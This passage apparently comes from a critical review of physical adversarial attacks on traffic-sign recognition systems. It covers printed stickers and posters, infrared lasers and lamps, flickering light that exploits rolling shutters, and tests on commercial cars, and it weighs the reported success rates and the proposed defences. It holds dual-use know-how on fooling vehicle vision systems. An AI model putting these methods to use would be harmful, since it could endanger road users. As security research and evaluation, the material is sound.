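Eykholt and colleagues combined simulated views with real photographs of signs because simulations can miss physical effects. Their main classifier, LISA-CNN, sorted US signs into 17 classes with 91% accuracy. A second classifier, GTSRB-CNN, used German signs, but with American stop signs in place of the German ones. The target was "speed limit 45" for LISA-CNN and "speed limit 80" for GTSRB-CNN.

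The researchers photographed each altered sign from 15 positions, at distances of 1.5 to 12 metres and angles of up to 60 degrees. For the drive-by test, they mounted a phone on a car, started recording about 76 metres from the sign and drove towards it at up to 20 mph. They classified every tenth frame of the video.

| Altered stop sign | Classifier | Photographs with the target class | Drive-by frames with the target class |
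|---|---|---|---|
| Poster that looks like a faded sign | LISA-CNN | 100% | 100% |
| Stickers resembling graffiti | LISA-CNN | 66.7% | Not reported |
| Abstract black and white stickers | LISA-CNN | 100% | 84.8% |
| Abstract black and white stickers | GTSRB-CNN | 80% | 87.5% |

The 100% result for the abstract stickers comes from 15 photographs, and some of the classifications were close. At 1.5 metres and 45 degrees, "speed limit 45" scored 0.37 and "stop" 0.31. The poster is the closest to a faint attack in the paper, and it had the best results. However, it covers the entire sign, and Eykholt and colleagues, who call it "subtle", did not test whether observers would notice it.

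They also cropped every image by hand so that the sign was framed as in the clean images they had used to design the attack. When they cropped the images of the abstract stickers at random, keeping most of the sign in view, targeted success fell to 70% on LISA-CNN and 60% on GTSRB-CNN, while untargeted success was 90% and 100%, respectively. With random cropping, the network often gave a different wrong answer rather than the right one.

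In October 2017, Lu and colleagues ran two standard detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the photographs and videos from an early version of the sticker paper. Both detectors found the altered stop signs about as well as real ones. Lu and colleagues gave no detection rates because they thought the result was too clear to need statistics.

They argued that close cropping had made the attack look more robust than it was. Cropping a sign exactly and resizing it to 32 by 32 pixels makes distant and near signs look much the same to the classifier, except that the distant one has less detail. A detector has to find the sign itself, and its boxes are rarely exact, so the pattern has to work wherever it falls within the box. YOLO also uses at least 64 by 64 pixels for each prediction, including the sign's surroundings.

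The random crops support part of this argument, since they reduced targeted success. But the experiment on the two detectors was a weak test of what an attacker could do. Eykholt and colleagues had calculated their stickers for a different network, so the result shows that the attack failed to transfer. The YOLO version was trained on COCO, a general collection of photographs with a class for stop signs but none for speed limits, so it could not have reported the attacker's target class. Lu and colleagues said they did not consider detectors immune.

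Two months later, part of the same group fooled both detectors in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017). The attacks worked on video and with physical objects, but only with large perturbations. Eykholt and colleagues also reported that an improved version of their method fooled a detector. The dispute ended with agreement that printed attacks on detectors are possible, and the changes that worked were easy to see.

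### DARTS and signs that change with the viewing angle

Sitawarin and colleagues replaced hand cropping with an automatic step that searched each frame for circles and passed them to a classifier trained on GTSRB. They altered real traffic signs, and also altered company logos and blank coloured discs to make the system recognise them as traffic signs.

For the real signs, the researchers made 440 digital attacks from 22 images. The classifier gave the attacker's chosen class in 54% of these attacks, and in 37% after random changes of perspective, brightness and size. The researchers then picked two altered traffic signs, two logos and two discs that had done well in the simulation and printed them 76 cm wide. They drove towards the signs at 16 km/h from about 25 metres away, with a camera behind the windshield. The classifier gave the chosen class in 92.8% of the frames for the altered traffic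 signs, 52.5% for the logos and 96.5% for the discs.

These percentages describe the best candidates, not the average attack. When the researchers tried the attacks on a second classifier without recalculating them, only 7% of the altered traffic signs worked digitally, but the best printed one succeeded in 96.7% of frames. An attacker can also choose the best candidates. The rates exclude frames in which the software found no sign. The altered signs also only had to be classified as a different speed limit, which the researchers thought might have made the attacks easier.

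The perturbations on traffic signs had an average L1 size of 37.7. If pixel values ran from 0 to 1, that is a change of about 3 out of 255 per color value when spread evenly over a 32-by-32 image. Changes in a few places could be much larger, and the average covers the digital attacks, not the two printed signs. DARTS describes such changes as imperceptible but reports no test with observers.

The paper also describes signs with a lenticular surface, the ribbed plastic used on postcards whose picture changes when they are tilted. A driver and a camera at different heights could see different signs. The classifier makes no error in this case, because a person at the camera's position would read the same sign. Sitawarin and colleagues photographed three such signs indoors from 1.9 metres away. The classifier correctly identified the image visible at each of three camera heights.

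This attack is difficult on the road because the driver and the camera must view the sign from different directions. With the lens used, those directions have to differ by at least 12.5 degrees, so at 10 metres from the sign, the driver's eyes and the camera would have to be 2.2 metres apart. A camera behind the windshield is much closer to the driver's eyes than that, so both would normally see the same picture.

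### One attack, three classifiers and two datasets

Most of these results come from one or two classifiers. To test whether they hold for others, Pavlitska and colleagues trained three standard sign classifiers on both LISA and GTSRB. CNN-small uses the LISA-CNN design, CNN-large uses the GTSRB-CNN design, and CNN-STN straightens the sign before classifying it.

The researchers attacked each network in two ways. The inconspicuous attack penalised large changes and bright colours, so that the result would look like dirt or graffiti. The visible attack dropped most of these penalties. The researchers printed the altered stop signs, pinned them to a white wall and moved a camera towards them from far away. The table gives the share of attempts that produced the attacker's chosen class.

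| Classifier | LISA, inconspicuous | LISA, visible | GTSRB, inconspicuous | GTSRB, visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-small | 100% | 100% | 1.7% | 39.1% |
| CNN-large | 52.0% | 61.0% | 2.7% | 4.6% |
| CNN-STN | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The visible attack succeeded at least as often as the inconspicuous one in every case. The training data made a larger difference than visibility did. The inconspicuous attack on CNN-small always succeeded when the network was trained on LISA, but almost never when it was trained on GTSRB, which has more images and classes. The well-known success on LISA-CNN is therefore a poor guide to sign classifiers in general. Each percentage comes from a single printed sign, so another print could give quite a different figure.

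The most informative case for near-invisible attacks is CNN-STN trained on LISA. The altered stop signs used against it looked nearly identical to the originals, and they worked as image files but not in print. Pavlitska and colleagues suggest that the changes may have been too faint. Another likely reason is that they prepared the attacks for changes in rotation, position, brightness and colour saturation, but apparently not for the changes in size that a camera records as it approaches a sign.

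The paper's text and tables disagree about CNN-STN's printed results as well as its digital score. According to the text, the attacks worked in three of four printed cases, but the table shows only one success. The text was probably meant to say that three failed, since it goes on to explain the poor results.

They also attacked five general-purpose networks, though only digitally, and two of them, MobileNetV2 and ShuffleNetV2, resisted both attacks. These two could still be vulnerable to other attacks, and the edge patches described next had their highest digital success rate on a later version of MobileNet.

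### Edge patches and generated pictures

The edge perturbation in *The Outline of Deception* is a narrow ring that leaves the digits and symbols uncovered. The attack is untargeted, so it lowers the score of the correct class, and any wrong class counts as a success.

The researchers printed altered Chinese signs on A4 paper, photographed them with a phone from 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres, and cropped the photographs. All four classifiers read the clean prints correctly. The altered prints fooled the classifier they were calculated for in 78.3% of cases, and the other three in 43.3% to 51.7%. Success fell with distance, and the longest distance tested corresponds to only about 5 metres from a full-size sign. On a sign 75 cm wide, the ring would be about 3 cm wide and cover little more than one pixel at 50 metres in the example above.

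The ring is also visible by the paper's own standard. The attack incurs no penalty until the ring's average colour differs from its surroundings by more than 12 units on a perceptual scale, and the paper describes differences of 10 or more as clearly noticeable. Drivers may well ignore a discoloured edge, though, which would make the attack inconspicuous.

Other recent work no longer relies on small changes. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses an image generator to produce posters that look like street art or advertisements but are detected as traffic signs. The method, DiffSign, is an appearing attack and needs no real sign.

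The researchers filmed 60 cm posters outdoors from up to 30 metres away and counted the frames in which the detector YOLO v5 detected the chosen sign. The fake 5 km/h limit succeeded in at least 96.6% of frames in sun, under cloud and at night. The fake stop sign succeeded in 85.4% of frames in sun but only 47.8% at night. It also transferred to six other detectors, with average success rates from 64% on YOLO v4 to 100% on Faster R-CNN. On YOLO v4, the rate fell from 100% within 10 metres to 17% between 25 and 30 metres.

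In a survey of 121 people, 21% took a DiffSign picture for a real sign, and 41% thought it likely to appear in daily life. So the posters are plainly visible, and most people find them a little odd. An older attack that adjusts individual pixels transferred much less well to other detectors. In a digital comparison, it succeeded in 98.6% of cases on the detector it was made for, but in only 0.5% to 20.4% on seven others. Large, recognisable shapes seem to survive both the camera and a change of detector better than fine patterns do.

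### From video frames to a complete car

Hand-held and drive-by tests include real ink, light and lenses, but they leave out most of the car's own vision system. Phones and action cameras differ from a car's camera in resolution, exposure and processing. In several of the tests, researchers cropped the sign by hand. The cars in the drive-by tests moved at 20 mph or less, which limits motion blur and gives the camera more frames of the sign.

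The success rates also depend on where the drive begins. At a constant speed, an attack that works only within the last 10 metres would succeed in 13% of the frames in a 76-metre approach, but 40% of those in a 25-metre approach. In both tests, the car would have read the sign correctly at every distance from which it could stop comfortably, but the success rate would not show this.

An attack's success also depends on how the car combines its readings. Under a simple majority vote, the target class would win if it appeared in 60% of the frames. In a car with spatial memorization, a few correct readings early on might count for more than many false ones later. None of the drive-by tests with phones or action cameras included such a memory, a map of speed limits or a system that acts on the result. To test all of these together with the manufacturer's own camera, researchers have to place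 printed signs in front of production cars.

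## Light that cameras record and people cannot see

People may notice a printed pattern, so an attacker can instead use light that cameras record but people cannot see. The pattern can then be as strong as the lamp and the surrounding daylight allow.

### Two differences between eyes and cameras

The human eye responds to light with wavelengths up to about 780 nanometres. Camera sensors are silicon chips that turn light into electric charge, which silicon can do if each photon has an energy of at least about 1.12 electronvolts. A photon's energy in electronvolts is about 1,240 divided by its wavelength in nanometres, so the limit for silicon is

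1,240 / 1.12 ≈ 1,100 nanometres

Light between the two limits is called near-infrared. A pixel measures how much light reaches it but not the wavelength. To record colour, the sensor has a red, green or blue filter over each pixel, and some infrared light gets through all three. *Invisible Reflections* (Sato, Bhupathiraju and colleagues, 2024) explains that this light appears in the image as a false colour, usually purple, magenta or orange. Most cameras also have a filter that blocks infrared light to keep the colours accurate, but some car cameras are built without it to record more light at night.

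The other difference is timing. Most car cameras have a rolling shutter, which exposes the sensor's rows of pixels one after another. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles*, tested a camera with 1,088 rows that starts exposing a new row every 30 microseconds, so the last row starts about 33 milliseconds after the first. If a lamp flickers during that time, the sensor exposes some rows while the lamp is bright and others while it is dark, which leaves stripes in the image. People see a steady light because the eye merges flashes that come faster than about 50 to 90 times a second.

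With either method, the camera image can change greatly while a person standing in front of the sign sees no change. Suppose an infrared spot covers 10% of a sign that fills a 32-by-32 image and raises the red and blue values there by 100 steps. The largest change to any value is then far above the usual budget of 8 steps, and the L2 size of the whole change is about 1,430, nearly ten times the certified radius in the earlier worked example.

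Pixel budgets therefore do not measure whether people can see such an attack. Visibility thresholds measured on screens do not apply either, because a screen turns the camera's data back into visible light, and anyone reviewing a recording of an infrared attack would see an obvious purple patch. People cannot see infrared light, but they can see a flickering lamp's average colour and brightness, so the sign may look lit or faintly tinted.

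### Four ways to put the light on a sign

Sato and colleagues pointed an infrared laser at signs, and Guo and colleagues used flickering coloured lamps in a system called GhostStripe. In *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues (2026) projected infrared patterns across the whole sign. In *The Spectrum Strikes Back*, Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues (2026) placed a spinning infrared display in front of the sign. All four groups also tested their attacks with a moving camera.

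| Experiment | Attacker chooses the wrong class? | Success with a moving camera | Top speed | Equipment near the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sato and colleagues | No | At least 80.5% | 13 km/h | Laser up to 25 m from the sign |
| Guo and colleagues | Only with a sensor attached to the car | 83.2% of frames on average at about 10 km/h | 30 km/h | Lamps and a device that tracks the car |
| Zimmer and colleagues | Yes | 84.5% to 99.4% of frames | 30 km/h | Lamp 2 m from the sign |
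| Kühr and colleagues | No | 23.1% to 98.2% of frames, depending on the network and the run | 10 km/h | Display on the sign itself |

The rates for the two untargeted attacks are not comparable with the others. All the speeds are well below those on most roads.

### Laser spots

In *I Can See the Light*, a 2021 paper, Wei Wang and others shone infrared lamps directly into car cameras to create false objects. An attacker would have to keep such a lamp aimed at a moving car. Sato and colleagues later avoided this problem by aiming a laser at the sign instead. A laser beam stays narrow over long distances, so the laser could be up to 25 metres from the sign.

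The attacker can query the target network and see its scores. A program simulates spots of light that vary in size, brightness and position, and searches for one that makes the network misread the sign. In the outdoor tests, the spot covered only 7% to 17% of the sign.

The researchers tested the attack with four infrared-sensitive cameras and two types of recognition system, a one-pass system and one with a separate classifier. The success rate reached 100% indoors with a still camera and was at least 80.5% outdoors with a moving vehicle. The paper's opening illustration shows a car mistaking a stop sign for a speed limit sign, but the attack was untargeted, so the attacker could not count on that result.

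The researchers also tested two defences. PatchCleanser, the mask-based certified defence, gave wrong certificates in at least 33.5% of cases, including some clean signs. The other looks for speckle, the grainy pattern that laser light forms when it reflects off a rough surface. It detected 96% of the attacks but also raised false alarms in 6.7% of the unattacked cases.

An attacker can avoid speckle detection altogether by using an ordinary infrared lamp instead of a laser, as Zimmer and colleagues did.

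### Infrared patterns with a chosen target

According to Zimmer and colleagues, attackers using earlier infrared methods could not choose which wrong class a sign was given, because a few spots of light left them too little to vary. Zimmer and colleagues put a patterned film in front of an infrared lamp to cast a pattern of small squares over the entire sign. Only ordinary light reaches the squares, while the rest of the sign has an infrared glow that only the camera records.

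To calculate the pattern, they needed to predict how the lamp would change the image. They photographed signs with and without infrared light and modelled each colour value as

V′ = V + ρ · V(red)

V and V(red) are the pixel's value and its red value without the lamp. ρ is a measured factor that differs between colours and falls as the surroundings get brighter. If ρ is 0.8 for red, for example, a red value of 100 becomes 180. If daylight then becomes four times as strong and the camera shortens its exposure to match, ρ falls to about 0.2 and the value rises only to 120.

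Daylight had a very clear effect in their digital tests. The table gives targeted success rates per image for a network trained on GTSRB. Lux measures the light falling on a surface.

| Light on the sign | Any speed limit to the lowest | Any speed limit to the highest | Stop sign to a speed limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 lux | 96.1% | 99.9% | 76.4% |
| 2,000 lux | 92.5% | 99.6% | 69.2% |
| 3,000 lux | 81.4% | 95.9% | 57.2% |
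| 4,000 lux | 41.1% | 62.7% | 15.1% |
| 5,000 lux | 4.7% | 10.4% | 1.3% |

Changing one speed limit into another was easier than changing a stop sign into a speed limit. A network trained on LISA was easier to fool at every light level, and even at 5,000 lux it classified 25.8% of the stop signs as the chosen speed limit.

For the physical tests, the researchers made ten patterns for each type of error. With a still camera, all ten of each type worked indoors. In a car park, nine of the ten patterns meant to make the system read a lower speed limit worked, as did eight of the ten meant to make it read a higher one and all ten meant to make it read a stop sign as a chosen speed limit. The paper's success rate of "up to 100%" comes from tests like these with a still camera.

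They then mounted the camera on a car's rear-view mirror and drove towards the sign from 30 metres away. The network misread the stop sign as the chosen speed limit in 96.3% of frames at 10 km/h and 84.5% at 30 km/h. A separate hiding attack succeeded in 79.8% of frames at 10 km/h and 85.7% at 30 km/h. Zimmer and colleagues attributed the fluctuations to small differences in the car's path and the hours between runs, so the effect of speed is unclear from these figures.

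In the drive with the most consistent results, the recognition system assigned the attacker's chosen class to 162 of 163 frames. A majority vote over frames would not correct an error that consistent, and a check for sudden changes between frames would find almost nothing. The attack differs in this way from printed patterns that work from only a few positions.

The physical tests took place at about 1,000 lux, and the lamp could not produce clear patterns above about 1,100 lux, although the researchers describe their attack as robust in bright light. Outdoor daylight is often above 10,000 lux even without direct sun. The results are good evidence that the attack works at dusk, at night, in deep shade and on very dull days, but they do not show that it works on an ordinary bright day.

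The attacker also needs access to a network's scores. Zimmer and colleagues argue that a substitute network is enough, because their patterns transferred between four networks at rates of 56% to 77%. However, they measured this only for untargeted attacks, which transfer more easily than targeted ones.

Common defences gave little protection. In digital tests on GTSRB, the untargeted attack succeeded on 95% of images without a defence, and on 62% to 68% after the researchers blurred the images or trained the network on attacked ones. To detect attacks, they then proposed counting the separate shapes in the sign's image. An infrared pattern adds many edges, so a general image-segmentation network finds more shapes on an attacked sign than on a clean one.

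With a still camera, this detector missed about 2% of the attacked images and accepted all 54 clean ones. With a moving camera, it missed 25.3% and wrongly flagged about 3% of the clean images, probably because distant signs are too small for it to separate the shapes. The researchers set the limit at 22 shapes for the still camera and 9 for the moving one using the same images they tested the detector on, so it would probably do somewhat worse on new images. They also did not test an attacker who deliberately uses fewer shapes.

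### A spinning infrared display

Kühr and colleagues used persistence of vision, which makes a fast-moving light look like a solid shape. Blades with small infrared lamps spin in front of the sign, and a camera with a long enough exposure records a bright disc or parts of one. The attacker can remotely switch the lamps on for a particular car and off again while the blades keep turning.

The researchers filmed a stop sign and a German 30 km/h sign from 5, 10, 15 and 20 metres and ran the videos through 12 networks. Only the seven trained on GTSRB could recognise the speed limit. ResNet-50 trained on GTSRB misread the stop sign in at least 99.7% of frames at every distance. A larger network, ConvNeXt base, misread it in at most 22.5% of frames, and the detector Faster R-CNN made no errors in seven of the eight combinations of distance and shape.

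Under attack, most of the networks still read the stop sign correctly at 5 metres and misread it only from further away. A car that relied on its latest reading would correct the error just before reaching the sign, probably too late to brake comfortably. A car that stores earlier readings might keep the error.

The most common misclassification was "no vehicles", which in Germany is an empty white disc with a red border. A speed limit sign looks roughly the same if the infrared glare hides its digits, so the network may be classifying the camera image reasonably. The attackers could not choose which wrong class the network would output, and the errors on real signs often differed from those in their simulation.

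For the driving test, the researchers attached a smaller display to a 30 km/h sign in an indoor car park and approached it from 30 metres at up to 10 km/h. They made five runs and tested seven networks. Although the set-up stayed the same, ConvNeXt base misread between 23.1% and 60.5% of frames per run, and ResNeXt-101 misread between 74.4% and 98.2%.

The display cannot work in bright daylight because the camera's exposure is too short to capture a full turn of the blades. In night tests with car headlights pointed at the sign, the full disc worked at least as well as it had by day. One network misread the stop sign at 5 metres in 73% of night frames, compared with 41% in the earlier test.

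### Blocking infrared light

A filter that blocks infrared light stops all three infrared attacks, and no software defence described here was nearly as effective. Kühr and colleagues tested this by filming the display with the same type of sensor, with and without a filter. Two networks misread every frame filmed without the filter, but when the filter removed the display from the image, both classified every frame correctly. A repeat of the test with a second shape gave the same result.

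Manufacturers seldom publish details of their cameras' filters, so it is hard to establish which cars on sale lack such a filter. Sato and colleagues and Zimmer and colleagues name the Tesla Model 3, but both cite Wei Wang's 2021 paper. Zimmer and colleagues add that sensing systems from Mobileye and Mercedes remain sensitive to near-infrared light. They informed both companies and Tesla of their findings but did not test the attack on any manufacturer's system.

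The cameras in these experiments are only a partial guide to how a car's camera would respond. Zimmer and colleagues used a hobbyist camera module without a filter for most tests, and Kühr and colleagues used a module with the same Sony sensor. In one indoor test, Zimmer and colleagues tried the camera that Guo and colleagues had used, and nine of ten patterns worked. That camera is closer to a real vehicle's equipment because it appears in the reference design for Apollo, the self-driving platform of the Chinese company Baidu. A production car may still process the camera's images differently.

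The main argument against filters is that they reduce the light a camera records at night. Zimmer and colleagues write that a filtered camera would have more trouble finding lane markings in the dark. Neither they nor Kühr and colleagues measured how much worse a car would drive, so it is unclear whether the loss would be serious or whether better sensors could make up for it. Fitting filters to cars already on the road would also be expensive.

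Some security cameras solve the problem with an infrared filter that moves aside after dark. This would help little in a car, because the infrared attacks work best in dim light, when the filter would not be in place. A car could instead compare images from a filtered and an unfiltered camera and treat any sign that looks different in the two images as suspect. The comparison would need testing, because the cameras would also differ in noise and viewing angle.

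Zimmer and colleagues covered a sign with a film that absorbs infrared light. The film made the sign harder to recognise in normal daylight, so it is not a simple alternative.

Software can also look for the false colour of infrared light. Kühr and colleagues wrote a program that searches for overexposed areas with more high red and blue values than high green values. It wrongly flagged only two of about 27,000 clean images, but it caught between 55% and 99% of the attacked images, depending on the size of the display and the lighting. It relies on the colour response of one sensor, so each camera model would need its own version.

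### GhostStripe and the rolling shutter

An infrared filter does not stop GhostStripe, which uses visible light. Guo and colleagues illuminated signs with coloured lamps that flicker too fast for people to notice. The light that the lamp adds to row v of the image is proportional to

g(v) = average of f(t) from v · t(row) to v · t(row) + t(exp)

- **f(t)** is the lamp's brightness at time t, between 0 and 1.
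- **t(row)** is the delay between the start of one row and the next.
- **t(exp)** is the exposure time of each row.

Because each row of the image averages the light over a different interval, changes in the light over time appear as changes from the top of the image to the bottom. The attacker can vary the red, green and blue light separately, but every stripe has to run straight across the sign, which limits the errors the attack can cause. With a still camera 16 metres away, the attack caused a stop sign to be classified as "speed limit 80" in over 99% of frames. But for a yield sign, the researchers list only one conflicting class that the attack produced in more than 60% of frames.

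The stripes must also stay in the same place on the sign. If the flicker is out of step with the camera, they drift from frame to frame, like the bars that sometimes roll across a filmed computer screen. The sign moves and grows in the image as the car approaches, so GhostStripe tracks the car from the roadside and adjusts the flicker continually.

This produced a fairly steady error, but the attacker could not choose it because the attack system did not detect when each frame began. To choose the wrong class, the researchers clipped a sensor onto the power cable of the car's camera and used changes in the current to detect the start of each frame. This requires physical access to the victim's car, for example through someone at a repair shop. An attacker with that access could tamper with the camera in simpler ways.

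The outdoor tests used a real car and a stop sign on partly cloudy days. The car drove at about 10 km/h, and the camera could record the whole sign at distances of 10 to 32 metres. The classifier was a small network trained on GTSRB.

| Version of the attack | Frames with any wrong class, average | Frames with the main wrong class, average |
|---|---|---|
| Flicker without adjustment to the car | 54.5% | 22.4% |
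| GhostStripe without a sensor on the car | 81.5% | About 50% |
| GhostStripe with a sensor on the car | Not less than 89.5% in any run | 83.2%, chosen by the attacker |

The widely quoted figure of 94% comes from the best run without the sensor. It is the share of frames in which the same wrong class appeared, though the attacker had not chosen that class. The best targeted run reached 97%, and the worst 56.6%. The target in these runs was "priority road", a sign that gives the driver the right of way and so contradicts a stop sign.

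These averages are for an attacker who knows the network's internals. When the attacker had access only to the network's outputs, the targeted version did almost as well, at 82.4%, but some other pairs of signs became much harder to attack. For example, the network read a speed limit of 80 as a stop sign in 99.6% of frames when the attacker had full knowledge, and in only 10.9% without it.

The targeted success rate stayed above 80% within 25 metres and fell to 46.7% where the camera first recorded the sign. Driving at 20 or 30 km/h made no noticeable difference. The attack had almost no effect on the detector, which framed the sign normally and passed the striped image to the classifier.

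The attack depends heavily on the camera's exposure time, because a long exposure blurs the edges of the stripes. The number of rows blurred is the exposure time divided by the time the camera takes to read one row. For this camera, that is 33 rows at 1/1000 second and 133 rows at 1/250 second. A 75 cm sign 20 metres away is about 150 rows tall, so the longer exposure blurs each edge over most of the sign. In a scale model of a road, the targeted attack worked at a wide range of distances with exposures of 1/750 second or less and failed completely at 1/250 second.

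GhostStripe works less well when the camera lengthens its exposure in the dark, but the spinning display needs a long exposure, so a camera cannot defend against both by changing its exposure time alone. Very bright light also weakens GhostStripe because it drowns out the lamps, and Guo and colleagues suggest that an attacker might have to avoid signs in direct sun.

### Changing the shutter

A global shutter exposes all rows at the same time, so a flickering lamp cannot produce stripes. The lamp could still change the colour or brightness of the whole sign from one frame to the next. Another defence is to expose the rows in a random order, which would scatter each stripe over the image.

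Guo and colleagues discuss both changes but tested neither. They expect the changes to add cost and place new demands on camera makers. They also suggest training networks on attacked images, comparing images from several cameras and checking signs against a map. Comparing cameras is promising because a second camera with a different lens or exposure would record different stripes. However, Apollo's traffic light recognition gives priority to one camera and uses another as a backup, and an attacker could concentrate on the main camera in a system built like that.

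### What people could still notice

People can still see the equipment that produces the invisible light. Zimmer and colleagues' lamp and film fit in a box about 20 cm long, which they say an attacker could hide behind a bush or a junction box. Sato and colleagues' laser can be placed much further from the sign, but both devices need a clear line to it. Invisible lasers can also injure people's eyes, which was one reason Kühr and colleagues chose low-power lamps.

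The spinning display is the easiest to find because it sits on or in front of the sign. Its blades look almost transparent while they turn, but the motor in the middle stays visible, and an inspector would find it even with the infrared lamps off. GhostStripe's lamps look like ordinary lighting, although a lamp shining on a traffic sign by day might seem odd. GhostStripe also needs a tracking device by the road and can attack only one car at a time.

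People can sometimes see near-infrared light and fast flicker. The eye's sensitivity fades gradually beyond red, so someone looking straight into a strong near-infrared lamp may see a faint red glow. Fast flicker can appear as a row of separate dots when a person's eyes move quickly. Zimmer et al. and Kühr et al. report no tests with observers, and Guo et al. leave such a study to future work, so their claims of invisibility rest on general knowledge of eyesight.

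An attacker can also use the car's own headlights instead of a lamp. *WIP: Adversarial Retroreflective Patches* (2024), a work-in-progress report, proposes patches of retroreflective material, which sends light back towards its source. Such a patch could look unremarkable by day and shine in the headlights at night. This attack is less stealthy than one using infrared light, because the driver sits close to the headlights and may also see the patch light up.

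## Tests on commercial vehicles

None of the experiments with infrared or flickering light tested a production car's built-in sign recognition system. Few groups have tested attacks on such systems, and none has shown that the change to the sign was invisible to observers.

### Grey patterns on speed limit signs

The first published successful attack on a commercial vehicle came from Harman International, a supplier of car electronics. In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019) extended the DARTS method to attack a car whose network they could not inspect. They calculated each pattern on their own classifier to make one speed limit look like another, using new random viewing conditions in every round. They also restricted the patterns to shades of grey, because speed limit signs are mostly black and white and a new colour would stand out.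 They thought people might mistake the result for wear or sun damage.

The researchers expected fewer than 5% of the patterns to work on the car, so they selected the most promising ones before printing. They showed about 1,500 altered signs on a television screen, photographed them from many angles at 7 to 15 metres, and ran the photographs through a second classifier. It misclassified about 100 of the signs in more than 90% of the views in which it classified the original correctly. The researchers chose by hand which of these signs to print.

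On a test track in Israel's Negev desert, the researchers drove the car past the printed signs for several laps at 30 to 70 km/h and recorded the sign reader's output from the car's internal data network. Around 40% of the printed signs fooled the car, and those signs fooled it on almost every lap.

The 40% is a share of carefully selected signs. It isn't a targeted success rate, because Morgulis and colleagues counted a drive as a success if the car reported the speed limit they had chosen or if the sign reader froze for about a minute. They counted a drive as a failure if the car reported nothing, although that is the goal of a hiding attack.

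The patterns had to be "relatively aggressive", in the researchers' words, to survive printing and still fool a classifier. The researchers judged visibility by eye because they found that the L1 and L2 norms did not reflect it well, and they did not test it with observers. The signs were inconspicuous at best. The paper does not name the car or the maker of its camera.

### Tape on a 35 mph sign

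In 2020, the security company McAfee published a test of two 2016 Teslas, a Model S and a Model X. Both used a camera system from the supplier Mobileye with the EyeQ3 chip. More than 40 million vehicles had Mobileye cameras at the time, though not all had this version.

The researchers first designed stickers that made their own webcam-based classifier read a 35 mph sign as 45. When they tested similar stickers with the Teslas, the display showed 85. The attack had transferred to the cars, but the specific error apparently came from the cars' software, not the researchers' choice. They could repeat it reliably, so an attacker could have deliberately caused a reading of 85, but the test does not show that the attacker could have chosen any other limit.

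They then removed stickers one at a time to find when the error disappeared. A single strip of black tape, about 5 cm long, on the first digit was still enough to cause it. This version of the attack required no calculation, and the tape made the 3 look slightly more like an 8 to people as well. The error may therefore have been an ordinary weakness in reading digits that the researchers happened to find through an adversarial attack.

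MIT Technology Review's *Hackers can trick a Tesla into accelerating by 50 miles per hour* called the sticker nearly imperceptible. It was inconspicuous rather than nearly imperceptible, since anyone who looked closely could see black tape on a white sign. McAfee writes that many people who saw the sign did not realise it had been altered, but reports no formal test.

MIT Technology Review also reported that both cars sped up by 50 mph. In McAfee's own account, the cruise control began to accelerate towards 85 mph, but the driver braked well before the car reached that speed.

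Later systems seem to have done better, though the evidence is thin. The attack failed when McAfee tried it on a 2020 vehicle with Mobileye's latest camera, but McAfee described this testing as very limited. Tesla had stopped using Mobileye's cameras in 2016, according to CBS News' *Tesla tricked into speeding by researchers using electrical tape*, and McAfee found that the newest Teslas did not appear to read signs at all. That has since changed, as Wang and colleagues list Tesla among the brands whose 2023 cars had sign recognition.

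### Four cars and three published attacks

Tests on one or two models cannot show how common a weakness is, so Wang and colleagues, from the University of California, Irvine, and Drexel University, tested four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. They name five candidates: the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. Under an agreement with the manufacturers, they do not reveal which four they tested, and call the cars C1 to C4.

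All three attacks were hiding attacks that used plainly visible stickers: RP2 (a version of Eykholt and colleagues' sticker attack for detectors), SIB (2019) and FTE (2022). The inventors had not released their code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt the attacks with the inventors' advice. Their versions of RP2 and FTE worked about as well as the published ones, and their version of SIB worked better.

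The researchers calculated each attack on two substitute detectors, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, which gave six altered stop signs and six altered 25 mph signs. On sunny afternoons, they drove each car three times towards every sign of a type it could read, on the roof of a car park. They counted an attack as successful if the car did not display a stop sign before passing it, or the speed limit when passing it. All the cars recognised the unaltered signs on every drive.

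| Car | Attacks that hid the stop sign | Attacks that hid the 25 mph sign | Remembers a sign that has disappeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 0 of 6 | Cannot read speed limits | No |
| C2 | 2 of 6 | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| C3 | Cannot read stop signs | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| C4 | Cannot read stop signs | 0 of 6 | Yes |

Two of the 30 combinations (6.67%) worked, and both hid the stop sign from C2 on all three drives. They were RP2 calculated on Faster R-CNN and SIB calculated on YOLO v5. Each failed when calculated on the other detector. In the original papers, the three attacks had transferred to other research networks at an average rate of 51.6%. FTE's inventors had also reported success on an unnamed commercial car, but their attack failed on all four cars in these tests.

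The result for C2 is worrying despite the low overall rate. RP2 hid the stop sign from this current car on every drive, although it had transferred to other research networks only 18.9% of the time. A commercial system can thus be easier to fool than a research network. Wang and colleagues suggest that the manufacturer may have tuned the system to avoid false alarms or used an older network, but they could not check either explanation without access to the system.

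With only three drives per combination, the individual results are uncertain. An attack that works 37% of the time would succeed on all three drives about 5% of the time, and one that works 63% of the time would fail on all three equally often. Wang and colleagues argue that more drives would probably not change the results, because the car already has many chances to read the sign on each approach. They also point out that 30 drives per sign would take at least ten hours, and the light would change during that time.

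The low speed probably made it harder to hide the sign from the car. Cars could travel at only 5 mph in the car park, so a car starting 50 metres away had about 22 seconds to detect the sign. At 30 mph it would have had less than 4 seconds. An attack that failed in these tests might do better on a real road, although motion blur could weaken it.

Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-reading systems sold in the United States in 2023. This estimate is generous because it counts every car sold by all five candidate brands, although the researchers tested one model from each of four. If the untested brand was Toyota, the other four account for only about 19%, and even that figure assumes each brand uses the same system in all its cars.

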